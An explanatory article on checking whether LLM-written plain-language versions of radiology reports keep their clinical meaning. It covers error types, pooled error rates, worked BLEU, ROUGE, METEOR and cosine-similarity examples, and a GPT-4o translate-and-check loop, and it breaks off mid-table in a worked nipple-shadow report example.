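# Checking that LLM-simplified radiology reports keep their clinical meaning

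## What radiology reports say and how a plain-language version can go wrong

In a radiology report, a radiologist (a doctor who specializes in medical imaging) records what an X-ray, CT, MRI or ultrasound examination showed and what it probably means. Radiologists write these reports in technical language for other clinicians, but patients increasingly read them too. Since 2022, a growing number of researchers have tried using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to rewrite the reports in plain language.

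The original report is the radiologist's text, and the lay version is the LLM's rewrite of it. A lay version is faithful if it keeps the clinically relevant content of the original and contradicts none of it. Most patients can't easily judge this themselves, because they would need to understand the original report. Another person or a program has to do the checking, which requires a clear account of what the original contains.

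### The parts of a report

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* suggests a format for radiology reports. The report begins with details of the patient and the examination, followed by relevant clinical information such as symptoms. In the body, the radiologist describes the procedure, gives the findings in anatomical and radiological terms, notes anything that may have limited what the examination could detect, compares the examination with earlier ones, and answers the referring doctor's question. The report ends with the impression, or conclusion, which gives a specific diagnosis where possible, a differential diagnosis (a list of possible explanations) where appropriate, and any follow-up tests the radiologist suggests.

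*All About Your Radiology Report*, a patient guide that the College and the Radiological Society of North America help to review, illustrates each part of a report with sample text. The sample patient is a 64-year-old woman with a history of breast cancer and new abdominal pain who has a CT scan of her abdomen and pelvis. Seven of the eleven lines of findings record only that something is normal or absent. Negative findings like these often contain the answer the patient most wants, even though they look like padding. Breast cancer can spread to bone, so for this woman "No aggressive osseous lesions" is good news that a lay version ought to keep.

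Other lines in the sample are hedged. The liver shows "probable" fatty change, and the kidneys contain spots too small to characterize that "likely reflect benign cysts". The impression lists three points: nothing on the scan explains the pain, the kidney spots need no further work-up, and the liver findings suggest fatty liver. According to the guide, when a scan covers a region that the report does not mention, the radiologist has usually looked there and found no problem.

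Recommendations normally appear in the impression. A companion guide, *How to Read Your Chest X-ray Report*, gives two typical examples. In the first, the radiologist finds a new nodule (a small round spot) in the left lung, cannot tell what it is from an X-ray, and advises a CT scan. In the second, the radiologist diagnoses pneumonia and advises another X-ray in four to six weeks to make sure it has cleared.

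A lay version can leave out some parts of a report. For example, the technique section records how staff performed the scan. The CT guide describes this section as not typically useful to the patient or even to the referring doctor, so leaving it out does no harm. Checking a lay version therefore requires judging which content is relevant as well as comparing the texts.

### Why patients now read them

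The patient guide *Talking to your doctor about your radiology report* warns patients that the report "is not written for you". Patients see it anyway, largely because laws and hospital software have changed.

In the United States the main cause is the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which led to rules against "information blocking", meaning practices that interfere with access to electronic health information. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act as mandating immediate release of records to patients. The official guidance is a little narrower. According to the government's *FAQ Topics* (2021), providers don't have to post results before a patient asks for them, but once a patient asks, they must respond promptly, and unnecessary delay may break the rules.

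Immediate release has made patients much more likely to read a report before the provider who ordered the imaging. Nelly Tan and colleagues studied outpatient imaging at one academic health system that had held results back for 36 hours until January 2022, when it began releasing them as soon as the radiologist finalized the report. The median time before a patient opened the report fell from 47.3 hours to 8.9, and the share of reports that the patient opened before the ordering provider did rose from 18.5% to 44.0%, according to a summary in Imaging Technology News (2024). Americans also have a separate right to obtain copies of their records on request. The deadline for providing them is being cut from 30 days to 15, with compliance due from July 2027, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's summary, *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (2026).

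Access in Britain is slower and less consistent. The NHS's *Viewing documents* page lists "reports from scans" among the documents from a family doctor's surgery that patients can open in the NHS App. For tests that a hospital ordered, the NHS's *Viewing test results* page describes only limited access, through a linked service called Patients Know Best. Some hospital trusts add a delay. Barts Health's *Using the NHS app* sets it at 28 days after the clinical team approves a radiology result, and QVH's *Patients will be able to access radiology results online* (2026) sets it at 28 days after reporting, so that a clinician can talk to the patient first.

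A patient reading a technical report alone can now paste it into a chatbot. Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026) describes an imaging-software executive who did this with the report on his own scan, and reports that 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions. A hospital that produces lay versions can arrange for someone to check them, but nobody checks the ones patients generate at home.

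### Omission, alteration and addition

An invented radiology report contains the lines "Small nodule in the left lung, likely benign. No pleural effusion. Repeat CT in 12 months." A faithful plain-language version might be "There is a small spot in your left lung. It is probably harmless. There is no fluid around your lungs. You should have another CT scan in a year."

An omission is a finding, qualifier or recommendation in the original that is missing from the lay version. If the LLM drops the last sentence, the patient learns about the spot but not about the second scan. An alteration is content whose meaning has changed, as when the lay version moves the spot to "your right lung" or changes "no fluid" to "some fluid". An addition is content that the original does not contain. "A CT scan uses X-rays to build up a detailed picture" is a harmless addition, but "the spot is a scar from an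 old infection" is an invented diagnosis. A subtler addition is "Your heart looks healthy" when the original does not mention the heart, because it gives the patient a normal finding that the radiologist did not report.

The definitions of omission and alteration overlap for hedges. Changing "likely benign" to "harmless" drops a qualifier, which is an omission, and makes the claim stronger than the radiologist's, which is an alteration. Either way, the patient now believes that no doubt remains.

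A plain-language version can change a report's meaning by dropping a short qualifier. *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* discusses the sentence "No evidence of pulmonary embolism to the lobar level". A pulmonary embolism is a clot in the arteries of the lung, and the last four words limit the finding to the larger branches, so clots in the smaller ones remain possible. An LLM could easily simplify the sentence to "no blood clots in your lungs", which rules out clots that the radiologist did not.

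*The rules of actionable reporting* says that the vast majority of imaging studies, if not all, involve some uncertainty, and it distinguishes appropriate expressions of that uncertainty from wording that merely avoids commitment. A plain-language version has to preserve the uncertainty in both cases, because the LLM has no access to the images and cannot distinguish the two.

It is harder to say how exactly a plain-language version must preserve the doubt. Khorasani and colleagues, whose work *Communication in radiology* cites, asked radiologists and referring physicians to rank 15 terms of probability from most to least certain, and the two groups agreed poorly. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025), which works with 2,066 pairs of a tentative finding and the sentence that expresses it, rejects expert ratings of single phrases as unreliable for much the same reason.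 Context also affects how certain a phrase sounds. "Probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history" convey different degrees of certainty, though both use "probably". A checker can therefore be confident that something went wrong when "likely" disappears altogether, but competent doctors will differ on whether "may be" is a fair rendering of "suspicious for".

Lost recommendations are easier to define, and two official investigations show what can happen when nobody acts on a report. New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner examined the case of a man whose doctors had diagnosed angina. A chest X-ray had shown a mass on his right lung and the radiology report recommended a CT scan, but the hospital did not act on it. The Commissioner's office found that the physician and the hospital service had breached their duties, but the radiology service had not. HSSIB, which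 investigates safety failures in England's health service, describes a patient whose family doctor looked up the tests from an earlier hospital stay and found an X-ray report of possible lung cancer. By then the patient had lost weight and was short of breath. Further tests confirmed the cancer, and the patient died about two months later.

In both cases the original report contained the warning, but the system around it failed. A patient who can read "you should have a CT scan" can also ask why nobody has booked it. A lay version that reports every finding correctly, including the shadow on the lung, but leaves out the recommended scan removes that safeguard.

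### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

Faithfulness depends on how the lay version compares with the original report. Much of the research on automatic scoring instead compares the lay version with a reference, an existing lay text that serves as the model answer. Two lay texts are much easier to compare, because a good lay version shares few technical words with the original and a program that counts shared words would give it a low score.

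Similarity to the reference and faithfulness to the original report can rank two simplifications in opposite order. Suppose the original report describes pneumonia in the right lower lobe and advises another X-ray in four to six weeks, and the reference reads, "You have an infection in the lower part of your right lung." One LLM writes, "The X-ray shows pneumonia at the bottom of your right lung. Have another X-ray in four to six weeks to check that it has cleared." This is faithful to the original but worded quite differently from the reference. Another LLM writes, "You have an infection in the lower part of your left lung." Eleven of its twelve words match the reference, but it names the wrong lung. The reference also omits the repeat X-ray, so even an exact copy of it would be incomplete.

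The same difficulty arises in professional reports before anyone simplifies them. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026), a study of how the choice of reference affects the scoring of chest X-ray reports, collects pairs of phrases that radiologists use for the same observation. One pair is "Bones are intact" and "Osseous structures are within normal limits," which have no content words in common. Outside research, the more basic problem is that a hospital with a new report to simplify has only the original and no reference.

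Neither comparison shows whether the radiologist read the images correctly. A faithful lay version of a mistaken report repeats the mistake.

Readability formulas, the most common automatic measure in this field, make neither comparison. The Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid grade is calculated only from the text being tested. "There is no sign of cancer in the left lung" has ten words and eleven syllables, which gives a grade of about 1.3. Changing "no" to "a" reverses the meaning but leaves the grade the same. Cutting a long sentence that contains a recommendation may even improve the grade.

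Readability formulas can also be unreliable at grading radiology reports. Alabed and colleagues point out that abbreviations, numbers and odd punctuation make it hard to tell where a sentence ends, which makes the scores unstable, and that a low grade does not guarantee comprehension. They still found large and consistent drops in grade. For CT, the average fell from 13.4 in the original reports to 7.3 in the lay versions. These drops are good evidence that the lay versions use shorter words and sentences, but they don't show whether any content was omitted, altered or added.

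### How often lay versions contain errors

The same review provides the broadest evidence on that question. Alabed and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2025 and found 38 studies in which lay people or clinicians had assessed LLM-simplified radiology reports, with a total of 12,922 lay versions. On a five-point scale, patients and other lay assessors rated their understanding of the original reports at 2.16 and of the lay versions at 4.04. These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, so a version that leaves out the difficult part can still score well.

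Clinicians' ratings relate more directly to faithfulness. Roughly, accuracy means that the plain-language version doesn't change or invent anything, and completeness means that it doesn't leave anything out.

| Clinicians' rating, 1 to 5 | Pooled mean | 95% confidence interval | Studies | Lay versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.45 | 4.27–4.63 | 27 | 11,400 |
| Completeness | 4.53 | 4.30–4.76 | 14 | 1,113 |
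| Suitability for release to patients | 3.93 | 3.10–4.77 | 3 | 165 |
| No potential for harm | 3.79 | 3.10–4.51 | 6 | 122 |

The lower two rows rest on few studies and have wide intervals, but the drop makes sense. A doctor can find a text accurate overall and still hesitate to send it to a patient unsupervised. The review attributes this hesitation to worries about errors, oversimplification and anxiety. Averages also hide rare failures. If clinicians gave 99 lay versions a 5 and one dangerous version a 1, the mean would be 4.96.

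Error counts are more informative here. Across 13 studies, a pooled 7.2% of lay versions had at least one error, meaning inaccurate, missing or fabricated information. The pooled rate for clinically significant errors was 0.9%, but this came from only two studies, which found such errors in 38 of 4,037 lay versions. At that rate, a department that released 1,000 lay versions a week would send out about nine with a clinically significant error. The rate may be different in practice. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* (Naidu, Muthyala and colleagues, 2026), a looser review of 49 studies that also covered translation and patient education, reported rates of harmful factual errors between 0 and 10%, depending on the task and the model.

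There are other reasons to be cautious about the pooled figures. Alabed and colleagues report very high heterogeneity, meaning results differed between studies by far more than chance would explain, and they could not adjust for likely causes such as scan type, report complexity and rating method. One study of MRI reports with two raters supplied 6,174 of the lay versions, nearly half the total. Most of the others were small, single-hospital studies.

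The studies also tested models that newer systems have long since overtaken. Thirty-five of the 38 used OpenAI's GPT models, mostly GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Clinicians rated GPT-4's lay versions considerably more accurate than GPT-3.5's (4.77 versus 4.09). Current models may well do better than the pooled averages, although the review has no data on them.

None of the 38 studies examined routine use in a hospital or patients who simplify their own reports. Alabed and colleagues suggest that clinicians could review and authorize each plain-language version before release, but say the extra work may make this impractical in most radiology departments. They consider it unresolved how best to verify these versions.

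## BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR tested on chest X-ray sentences

If clinicians don't have time to read every lay version before release, a department may want a program to do some of the checking. The simplest programs count the words that two texts share. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR are the best-known scores of this kind. Researchers built them in the early 2000s, BLEU and METEOR to rate machine translations and ROUGE to rate summaries. Each score measures how closely the machine's text, the candidate, matches a human-written reference.

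### How the three scores work

Human judges could take months to rate a translation system, so in 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed *BLEU* as a quick substitute. It compares the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a machine translation, the candidate, with those in a human translation, the reference. For each n, it calculates a precision, pₙ, which is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It "clips" the count so that each n-gram is counted at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. For example, if the reference is "The cat is on the mat" and the candidate is the word "the" repeated seven times, clipping lowers p₁ from 7/7 to 2/7.

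Precision alone favors very short texts, since a two-word candidate can easily match in full. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the candidate's length c and the reference's length r:

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

This is the standard version, BLEU-4. BLEU-1 uses only single words, and BLEU-2 takes the square root of p₁ × p₂. The formula multiplies the precisions, so if any of them is zero, the score is zero.

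A summary has to cover the important content, so Lin, in *ROUGE*, measured recall instead, the share of the reference that turns up in the candidate:

ROUGE-N = matching n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the reference

A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The length of that series divided by the length of the reference gives a recall R, and divided by the length of the candidate it gives a precision P. ROUGE-L combines them:

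ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP ÷ (R + β²P)

Precision and recall count equally when β = 1, and only recall matters when β is very large. Lin's example shows why word order is worth including. The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have the same ROUGE-2 score against the reference "police killed the gunman", because each shares one word pair with it, "the gunman". Their ROUGE-L scores are 0.75 and 0.5, respectively.

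Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, wanted a translation score that included recall and could match words that were not identical. METEOR pairs each word of the candidate with at most one word of the reference. It looks first for identical words, then for words with the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers", and then for synonyms listed in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. It then calculates:

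Fmean = 10PR ÷ (R + 9P)

Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks ÷ matched words)³

METEOR = Fmean × (1 − Penalty)

The first formula weights recall nine times as heavily as precision. A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent in both texts. Scrambled text breaks into many chunks and can lose up to half its score.

None of these formulas includes the clinical importance of a word. "No" and "left" count for as much as "the".

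### A reversed finding and a correct paraphrase

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *X-ray Made Simple*, point to two sentences that differ by one word: "there is a focal consolidation" and "there is no focal consolidation". A consolidation is an area of lung filled with fluid or other material instead of air, often because of pneumonia, so the two sentences mean opposite things for a patient.

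The second sentence is the reference. Four of the candidate's five words match, and so do two of its four word pairs, "there is" and "focal consolidation". The sentences are equally long, so the brevity penalty is e⁰ = 1, BLEU-1 is 0.8, and BLEU-2 is √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.63. The longest common subsequence has four words, so ROUGE-L is also 0.8. For METEOR, precision and recall are both 0.8, and the four matched words form two chunks, so the penalty is 0.5 × (2/4)³ = 0.0625 and the score is 0.75.

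BLEU-4 is zero here because no run of three words matches. The harmless rewording "There is no localized consolidation" also gets a BLEU-4 of zero against the same reference. Its BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L are again 0.8, so none of these scores distinguishes a synonym from a reversal in meaning.

A correct lay paraphrase scores much lower. Zhao and colleagues' data pair the original sentence "No evidence of pleural effusion" with the lay translation "There is no extra fluid around the lungs". Only one of the translation's eight words, "no", appears in the original, so BLEU-1 is 0.125. No two-word sequence matches, so BLEU-2 is zero. METEOR's synonym step doesn't help, because it matches single words, and the lay equivalent of "pleural effusion" is the phrase "extra fluid around the lungs".

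The table compares these results with those for a false sentence in technical language, "There is a pleural effusion". All ROUGE-L scores use β = 1.

| Candidate | Compared with | Meaning | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a focal consolidation | There is no focal consolidation | Reversed | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| There is no extra fluid around the lungs | No evidence of pleural effusion | Kept | 0.13 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
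| There is a pleural effusion | No evidence of pleural effusion | Reversed | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The last two rows have the same original sentence. The version that states the opposite of what the radiologist found scores higher on every metric than the faithful one.

### The test on report sentences

Zhao and colleagues went beyond hand-picked examples, which can make almost any score look unreliable, and compared average scores over two sets of sentence pairs. They were mainly interested in AI systems that write a report directly from a chest X-ray. Researchers usually rate these systems by word overlap with the radiologist's report. Because radiologists reuse stock phrases, the team suspected that a system could score well by reproducing those phrases while getting the findings wrong.

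In one example, Zhao and colleagues compare "There is a definite focal consolidation, no pneumothorax is appreciated" with "There is no focal consolidation, effusion, or pneumothorax". (A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall.) The first sentence reports a consolidation that the second rules out, yet they report a BLEU-1 above 0.6 for the pair. Counting by hand, six of the first sentence's ten words match, or seven of eleven if the comma counts as a word.

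The researchers tested two sets of sentence pairs, the first with similar wording but different meanings and the second with different wording but the same meaning. A useful score would be higher for the second set. They scored the pairs of professional sentences, then scored lay translations of the same sentences, which they had produced with OpenAI's GPT-4o, against each other.

| Average score | Different meaning, similar wording | Same meaning, different wording |
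|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1, professional sentences | 0.644 | 0.192 |
| METEOR, professional sentences | 0.627 | 0.386 |
| BLEU-1, lay translations | 0.312 | 0.381 |

For the professional sentences, BLEU-1 and METEOR both gave higher scores to pairs that disagreed than to pairs that agreed. BLEU-1 was more than three times as high for the pairs that disagreed. The gap was smaller for METEOR, probably because it can match stems and synonyms and has no brevity penalty.

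Even BLEU-4, the strictest version, which requires matching runs of up to four words, failed on the first set. The professional pairs in that set averaged 0.312. In Papineni and colleagues' experiment, the better of the two human translators scored 0.257 on news stories, against two references. The comparison is loose because the texts and the number of references differ, but BLEU's designers would not have seen a BLEU-4 of 0.3 as a failure.

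The order reversed in the lay translations, and two of the paper's example pairs help explain why. In the first pair, one X-ray shows "a normal cardiomediastinal contour and heart size" and the other "low lung volumes and a mildly enlarged heart size". The cardiomediastinal contour is the outline of the heart and the center of the chest. Both sentences contain "The chest x-ray shows", "a", "and" and "heart size", so eight of the candidate's eleven words match, and BLEU-1 is about 0.61 after the brevity penalty.

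In the second pair, "Impression: No acute cardiopulmonary process" means the same as "The impression is that there's no acute cardiac or pulmonary process". The low score comes mostly from the difference in length, though Zhao and colleagues attribute it to phrasing. Four of the candidate's five words match, but the reference has eleven words, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 11/5), or 0.30, and BLEU-1 is 0.24.

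GPT-4o simplified the second pair, whose sentences agree in meaning, to "No serious heart or lung issues" and "The conclusion is no serious heart or lung issues". "Cardiopulmonary" and "cardiac or pulmonary" both became "heart or lung". All six candidate words now match, and BLEU-1 rises to 0.61 even after the brevity penalty. For the first pair, whose sentences disagree, BLEU-1 falls to 0.51.

The second effect is clearer in longer runs of words. For pairs with different meanings, average BLEU-2 fell from 0.505 in the professional sentences to 0.116 in the lay ones, and BLEU-4 fell from 0.312 to 0.042. Most of the matches in the professional sentences came from stock phrases.

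How much this proves depends on how Zhao and colleagues chose the pairs. They write that they constructed the two sets, but they give neither the number of pairs nor a rule for selecting them. Sentences collected for their similar wording will get high word-overlap scores almost by definition. The figures 0.644 and 0.192 show that such pairs exist in radiology and how badly the scores can rank them, but they can't show how often a word-overlap score would mislead someone on ordinary reports.

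The lay results are more interesting, assuming that the researchers selected pairs by their professional wording. Rewording extreme cases tends to make them less extreme, so some narrowing of the gap was expected. Narrowing alone wouldn't put the agreeing pairs ahead, which suggests that the plain wording helped. But the lead is only about 0.07, and readers can't judge how much of it is due to chance without knowing the number of pairs. Averages this close would also be little help in deciding whether to accept a single sentence.

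The lay comparison also differs from a hospital's task because both sentences in each pair were lay translations. A hospital could ask an LLM for a second lay version and compare the two, but both might contain the same mistake. In the first example pair, GPT-4o translated the normal heart size and outline as "a normal heart and chest", which is a broader reassurance than the radiologist gave. If a second translation used the same words, the two would match perfectly despite this mistake.

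Zhao and colleagues also scored the pairs with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and judged that method more robust than word overlap.

### Why comparison with the original penalizes simplification

A hospital without a reference simplification might score the lay version against the original report. An exact copy of the original would then score highest without helping the patient, and nearly every switch to plainer words would lower the score.

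Explanations cause a related problem. Suppose a lay version keeps the technical sentence and explains the term: "No evidence of pleural effusion, which is extra fluid around the lungs." Only five of the twelve words match the original, so BLEU-1 drops from 1 to 0.42. It drops by the same amount for "No evidence of pleural effusion, but a tumor in the left lung", which also has twelve words. ROUGE-1 recall stays at 1 for both sentences because they contain every word of the original. Neither score can therefore be used to tell the helpful explanation from the invented tumor.

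An appendix to *X-ray Made Simple* offers some evidence of the penalty on complete reports. Zhao and colleagues had two chatbots, Kimi and DeepSeek, simplify English translations of reports from PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays. They gave each chatbot two prompts, one with example lay reports. The appendix doesn't specify the reference texts for BLEU, but they were probably the original reports. The originals scored 26 on Flesch Reading Ease, where a higher number means easier text.

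| Lay reports from PadChest | Flesch Reading Ease | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi, prompt with examples | 73 | 0.065 |
| Kimi, basic prompt | 69 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek, basic prompt | 68 | 0.084 |
| DeepSeek, prompt with examples | 64 | 0.188 |

In the four PadChest rows, BLEU was lower for text that was easier to read, so a department that chose a system by BLEU would have picked the one whose output was hardest to read. Four rows are too few to establish a rule, and the pattern did not hold in MIMIC-CXR, the other collection, where the easiest of three sets of lay reports had a slightly higher BLEU than the hardest (0.087 against 0.073).

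BLEU also has no sensible pass mark. Papineni and colleagues found that the same human translator scored 0.347 against four references and 0.257 against two, because more references provide more chances to match. If a competent human translation can score only about 0.25, a BLEU of 0.07 for a lay version is little evidence of whether it is faithful.

### What the scores are still good for

The bias toward copying has one practical use, which is finding reports that the LLM returned almost unchanged. A lay version with a BLEU close to 1 against its original has hardly been simplified. A program could score each sentence this way and flag passages of leftover jargon. The reversal problem doesn't matter here, because nobody treats a high score as a pass.

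Word overlap is also suitable for regression tests, in which developers rerun a system on the same inputs after changing it. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for a similar purpose, to help developers monitor the effect of daily changes, and noted that the score only needs to agree with human judgment on average over a whole test collection. A hospital could keep a few hundred original reports with lay versions that clinicians have approved, then rerun the originals and score the new output against those versions whenever the supplier updates the model or someone edits the prompt. If the average fell sharply, staff would know to read the new output. An unchanged average would be weaker evidence that the output was still accurate, since a few reversed findings barely affect it.

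These scores match human ratings much better when averaged over many texts than on a single text. When Banerjee and Lavie used METEOR to rank whole Chinese-to-English translation systems, its correlation with human ratings was 0.964, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For individual sentences from the same data, it was 0.331. They also warn that BLEU can be meaningless for a single sentence. The scores are therefore weakest when a clinician has to decide whether to release a particular report.

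A good lay reference improves matters, though less than one might hope. The faithful lay version of the invented nodule report, with its small spot in the left lung and its repeat scan in a year, has 29 words. With that text as the reference, the scores for several changed versions are:

| Change to the lay version | Effect on the patient | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-1 recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last sentence, with the repeat scan, removed | Misses the follow-up | 0.64 | 0.69 |
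| "left lung" becomes "right lung" | Wrong side | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| "no fluid" becomes "some fluid" | Reversed finding | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| "probably" removed | False certainty | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Last sentence becomes "You should have a repeat scan in 12 months" | None | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The missing recommendation clearly lowers the scores because a whole sentence is gone. The other three errors lower them less than the harmless rewording in the last row does, so any cut-off strict enough to catch those errors would also reject a faithful text. With a good reference, word overlap can help find large omissions, but it is nearly useless for detecting single-word changes.

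Some researchers use the scores as a first screen and then have people check the facts. Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, did this with German reports on thrombectomy, a procedure in which a doctor removes a clot from a brain artery through a catheter. The models wrote summaries for professionals, not lay readers. The team trained seven models on 1,900 reports and tested them on another 100, using BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and one embedding-based score to compare the summaries with the impressions radiologists had already written. Two radiologists then checked summaries from the four best-scoring models against the detailed findings.

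The screen removed a weak model, OpenBioLLM-8B, which came last on every score. It was less helpful for choosing among the better models. BioMistral-7b led on most measures, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.47 and a METEOR of 0.46. But when the radiologists checked whether the summaries correctly stated how many times the doctor had passed the catheter through the artery, mistral-7b-instruct was right most often. It gave the correct number in 29 of the 38 summaries that mentioned one, a significantly better rate than BioMistral-7b's. Gemma-2-9b mentioned the number in 56 summaries but got it right in only 23.

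In one case that Eminovic and colleagues reproduce, the patient bled during the procedure, but the bleeding stopped by itself. None of the models' summaries mentioned the bleeding, and they stated that there were no complications. The radiologists could catch this because they had the detailed findings. They did not examine summaries from the three models that the screen eliminated, so the study can't show whether one of those was more accurate than its word-overlap scores suggested.

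## A sentence-similarity threshold that accepts or rejects lay translations

Word-overlap scores can't match "pleural effusion" with "extra fluid around the lungs". Embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent texts, often can, because texts that people use in similar ways get similar numbers. Zhao and colleagues used embeddings to check each lay translation automatically, much as a hospital might want to, and added only those that passed to their dataset.

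### How a sentence becomes an embedding

A language model splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of numbers for each one. The numbers depend on the surrounding words, so "mass" gets different numbers in "a mass in the left lung" and "body mass". The model then combines the token lists into a single list for the sentence. *Quantum-inspired Embeddings Projection and Similarity Metrics for Representation Learning* (2025) describes two common methods, averaging all the token lists or using only the list for a special token added to the sentence. For a given model, the combined list is the same length for every sentence, which may be 384 numbers for a small model and 2,560 for a larger one.

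BERT, a language model from 2018, originally had to process both sentences of a pair together to compare them, so finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took about 50 million computations, or 65 hours. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) trained BERT to produce a separate embedding for each sentence, which cut the time to about five seconds.

Developers train these models on texts that should end up close together or far apart. Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *QureRadEmbed*, did this for a model specialized in radiology. Some of their training examples are triplets, which consist of an anchor (a), a positive (p) that agrees with it, and a negative (n) that differs in a clinically important way. The anchor might be "small nodule in the right upper lobe", the positive "tiny nodule in the upper part of the right lung", and the negative "small nodule in the left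 upper lobe". The training program calculates a loss for each triplet:

loss = max(0, s(a,n) − s(a,p) + m)

Here s is the similarity of two embeddings and m is a margin. Prabhu and colleagues used a margin of 0.45 for triplets about left and right. With that margin, if the positive has a similarity of 0.85 to the anchor and the negative has 0.80, the loss is 0.80 − 0.85 + 0.45 = 0.40. The program adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which reaches zero when the positive's similarity is at least 0.45 higher than the negative's.

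This training teaches the model to rank pairs, but it doesn't give similarity values a fixed meaning, so 0.8 in one model can mean something different from 0.8 in another. If developers choose examples mainly to train a model to find texts on the same topic, those examples do little to teach it to distinguish a nodule on the left from one on the right.

### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, A and B:

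cos(A, B) = (A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + … + AₙBₙ) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

|A| is the length of A, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Take two embeddings with only two numbers each, A = (3, 4) and B = (0, 5). The top of the fraction is 3 × 0 + 4 × 5 = 20. Both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Doubling B to (0, 10) leaves the cosine at 0.8, because only the direction matters. For A and (4, −3), which are at right angles, the cosine is zero.

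Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but unrelated texts often score well above zero. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026), a study of drug side effects, found cosines of about 0.30 to 0.40 between explanations that answered unrelated questions. A cosine of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that a lay translation keeps 70% of the report's meaning.

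Cosine similarity is also symmetric, as Prabhu and colleagues point out. Swapping the original and the lay version gives the same score, so a low score can't show whether the lay version omits or adds information.

### The acceptance loop

Zhao and colleagues built two datasets of 50,000 items each from the chest X-ray reports in MIMIC-CXR. One pairs single sentences with lay translations, and the other pairs complete reports with lay versions. The report-level set has been online since at least June 2024, according to Hugging Face's *LaymanRRG* page, and other researchers have used the data, including in the BioLaySumm 2025 contest.

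The reports contained about 490,000 sentences, many of them near-duplicates. The team's program went through them and kept a sentence only if its cosine similarity to every sentence already kept was no higher than 0.8. About 50,000 sentences remained, and these went through the following loop:

1. GPT-4o receives a batch of 50 original sentences and translates each into plain language. The prompt includes sample translations to show the format.
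2. An embedding model called GritLM produces embeddings of each original sentence and its translation, and the program calculates their cosine similarity.
3. GPT-4o receives the originals and translations together. The prompt asks whether each translation is consistent with its original and equally detailed, and tells GPT-4o to modify any that isn't.
4. A translation that passes both checks enters the dataset. If it fails either check, it goes back for another attempt.

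The team followed 100 samples through this loop and found that the refinement ended after three rounds.

GritLM was a strong choice of embedding model in 2024. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024), which introduced it, reports that the 7-billion-parameter version outperformed all earlier open models on a broad embedding benchmark. Its similarity scores for sentence pairs had a correlation of 83.4 with human ratings, where 100 is perfect. Checking a lay version is closer to the benchmark's summarization task, which uses the similarity scores to rate machine-written summaries, and there the correlation was only 30.4.

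The correctness check has a different weakness. GPT-4o reviews its own translations, so if it misinterprets a term while translating, it may well misinterpret it again while checking. LLMs can also be too lenient in such comparisons. In *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025), even the best of four small models tended to give overly high scores to reports that differed by a single negation.

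Zhao and colleagues do not make clear how similar a translation had to be to pass. They give a threshold of 0.8 for removing duplicates and for evaluating reports, but the pseudocode for the acceptance loop shows the threshold only as a symbol. Two sentences in the paper's worked example finished below 0.8, so the loop probably used a lower threshold or did not apply 0.8 strictly. It may, for example, have stopped once GPT-4o made no further changes. A hospital copying the loop would have to choose its own threshold.

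### The nipple-shadow report

The worked example is a four-sentence chest X-ray report. The radiologist saw a faint round spot over the base of each lung "which could represent nipple shadows". A nipple can look like a lung nodule on an X-ray, and some nodules are cancerous, so the radiologist recommended another X-ray with markers on the nipples. If the spots line up with the markers, they are nipples. The radiologist also saw faint changes low in both lungs, probably from atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) or aspiration (inhaled food or liquid), and found no evidence of pneumonia.

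The table gives the key wording of each sentence and its cosine similarity to the original, first for GPT-4o's initial translation and then for the refined version. The next round changed nothing, so the loop ended.

| Original | Initial translation | Cosine | Refined translation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots "could represent nipple shadows" | "might just be shadows caused by nipples" | 0.776 | "are most likely just shadows from nipples" | 0.778 |
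| Repeat X-ray "to confirm and exclude underlying pulmonary nodule" | "to be sure" | 0.731 | "to confirm and exclude any underlying lung nodules" | 0.911 |
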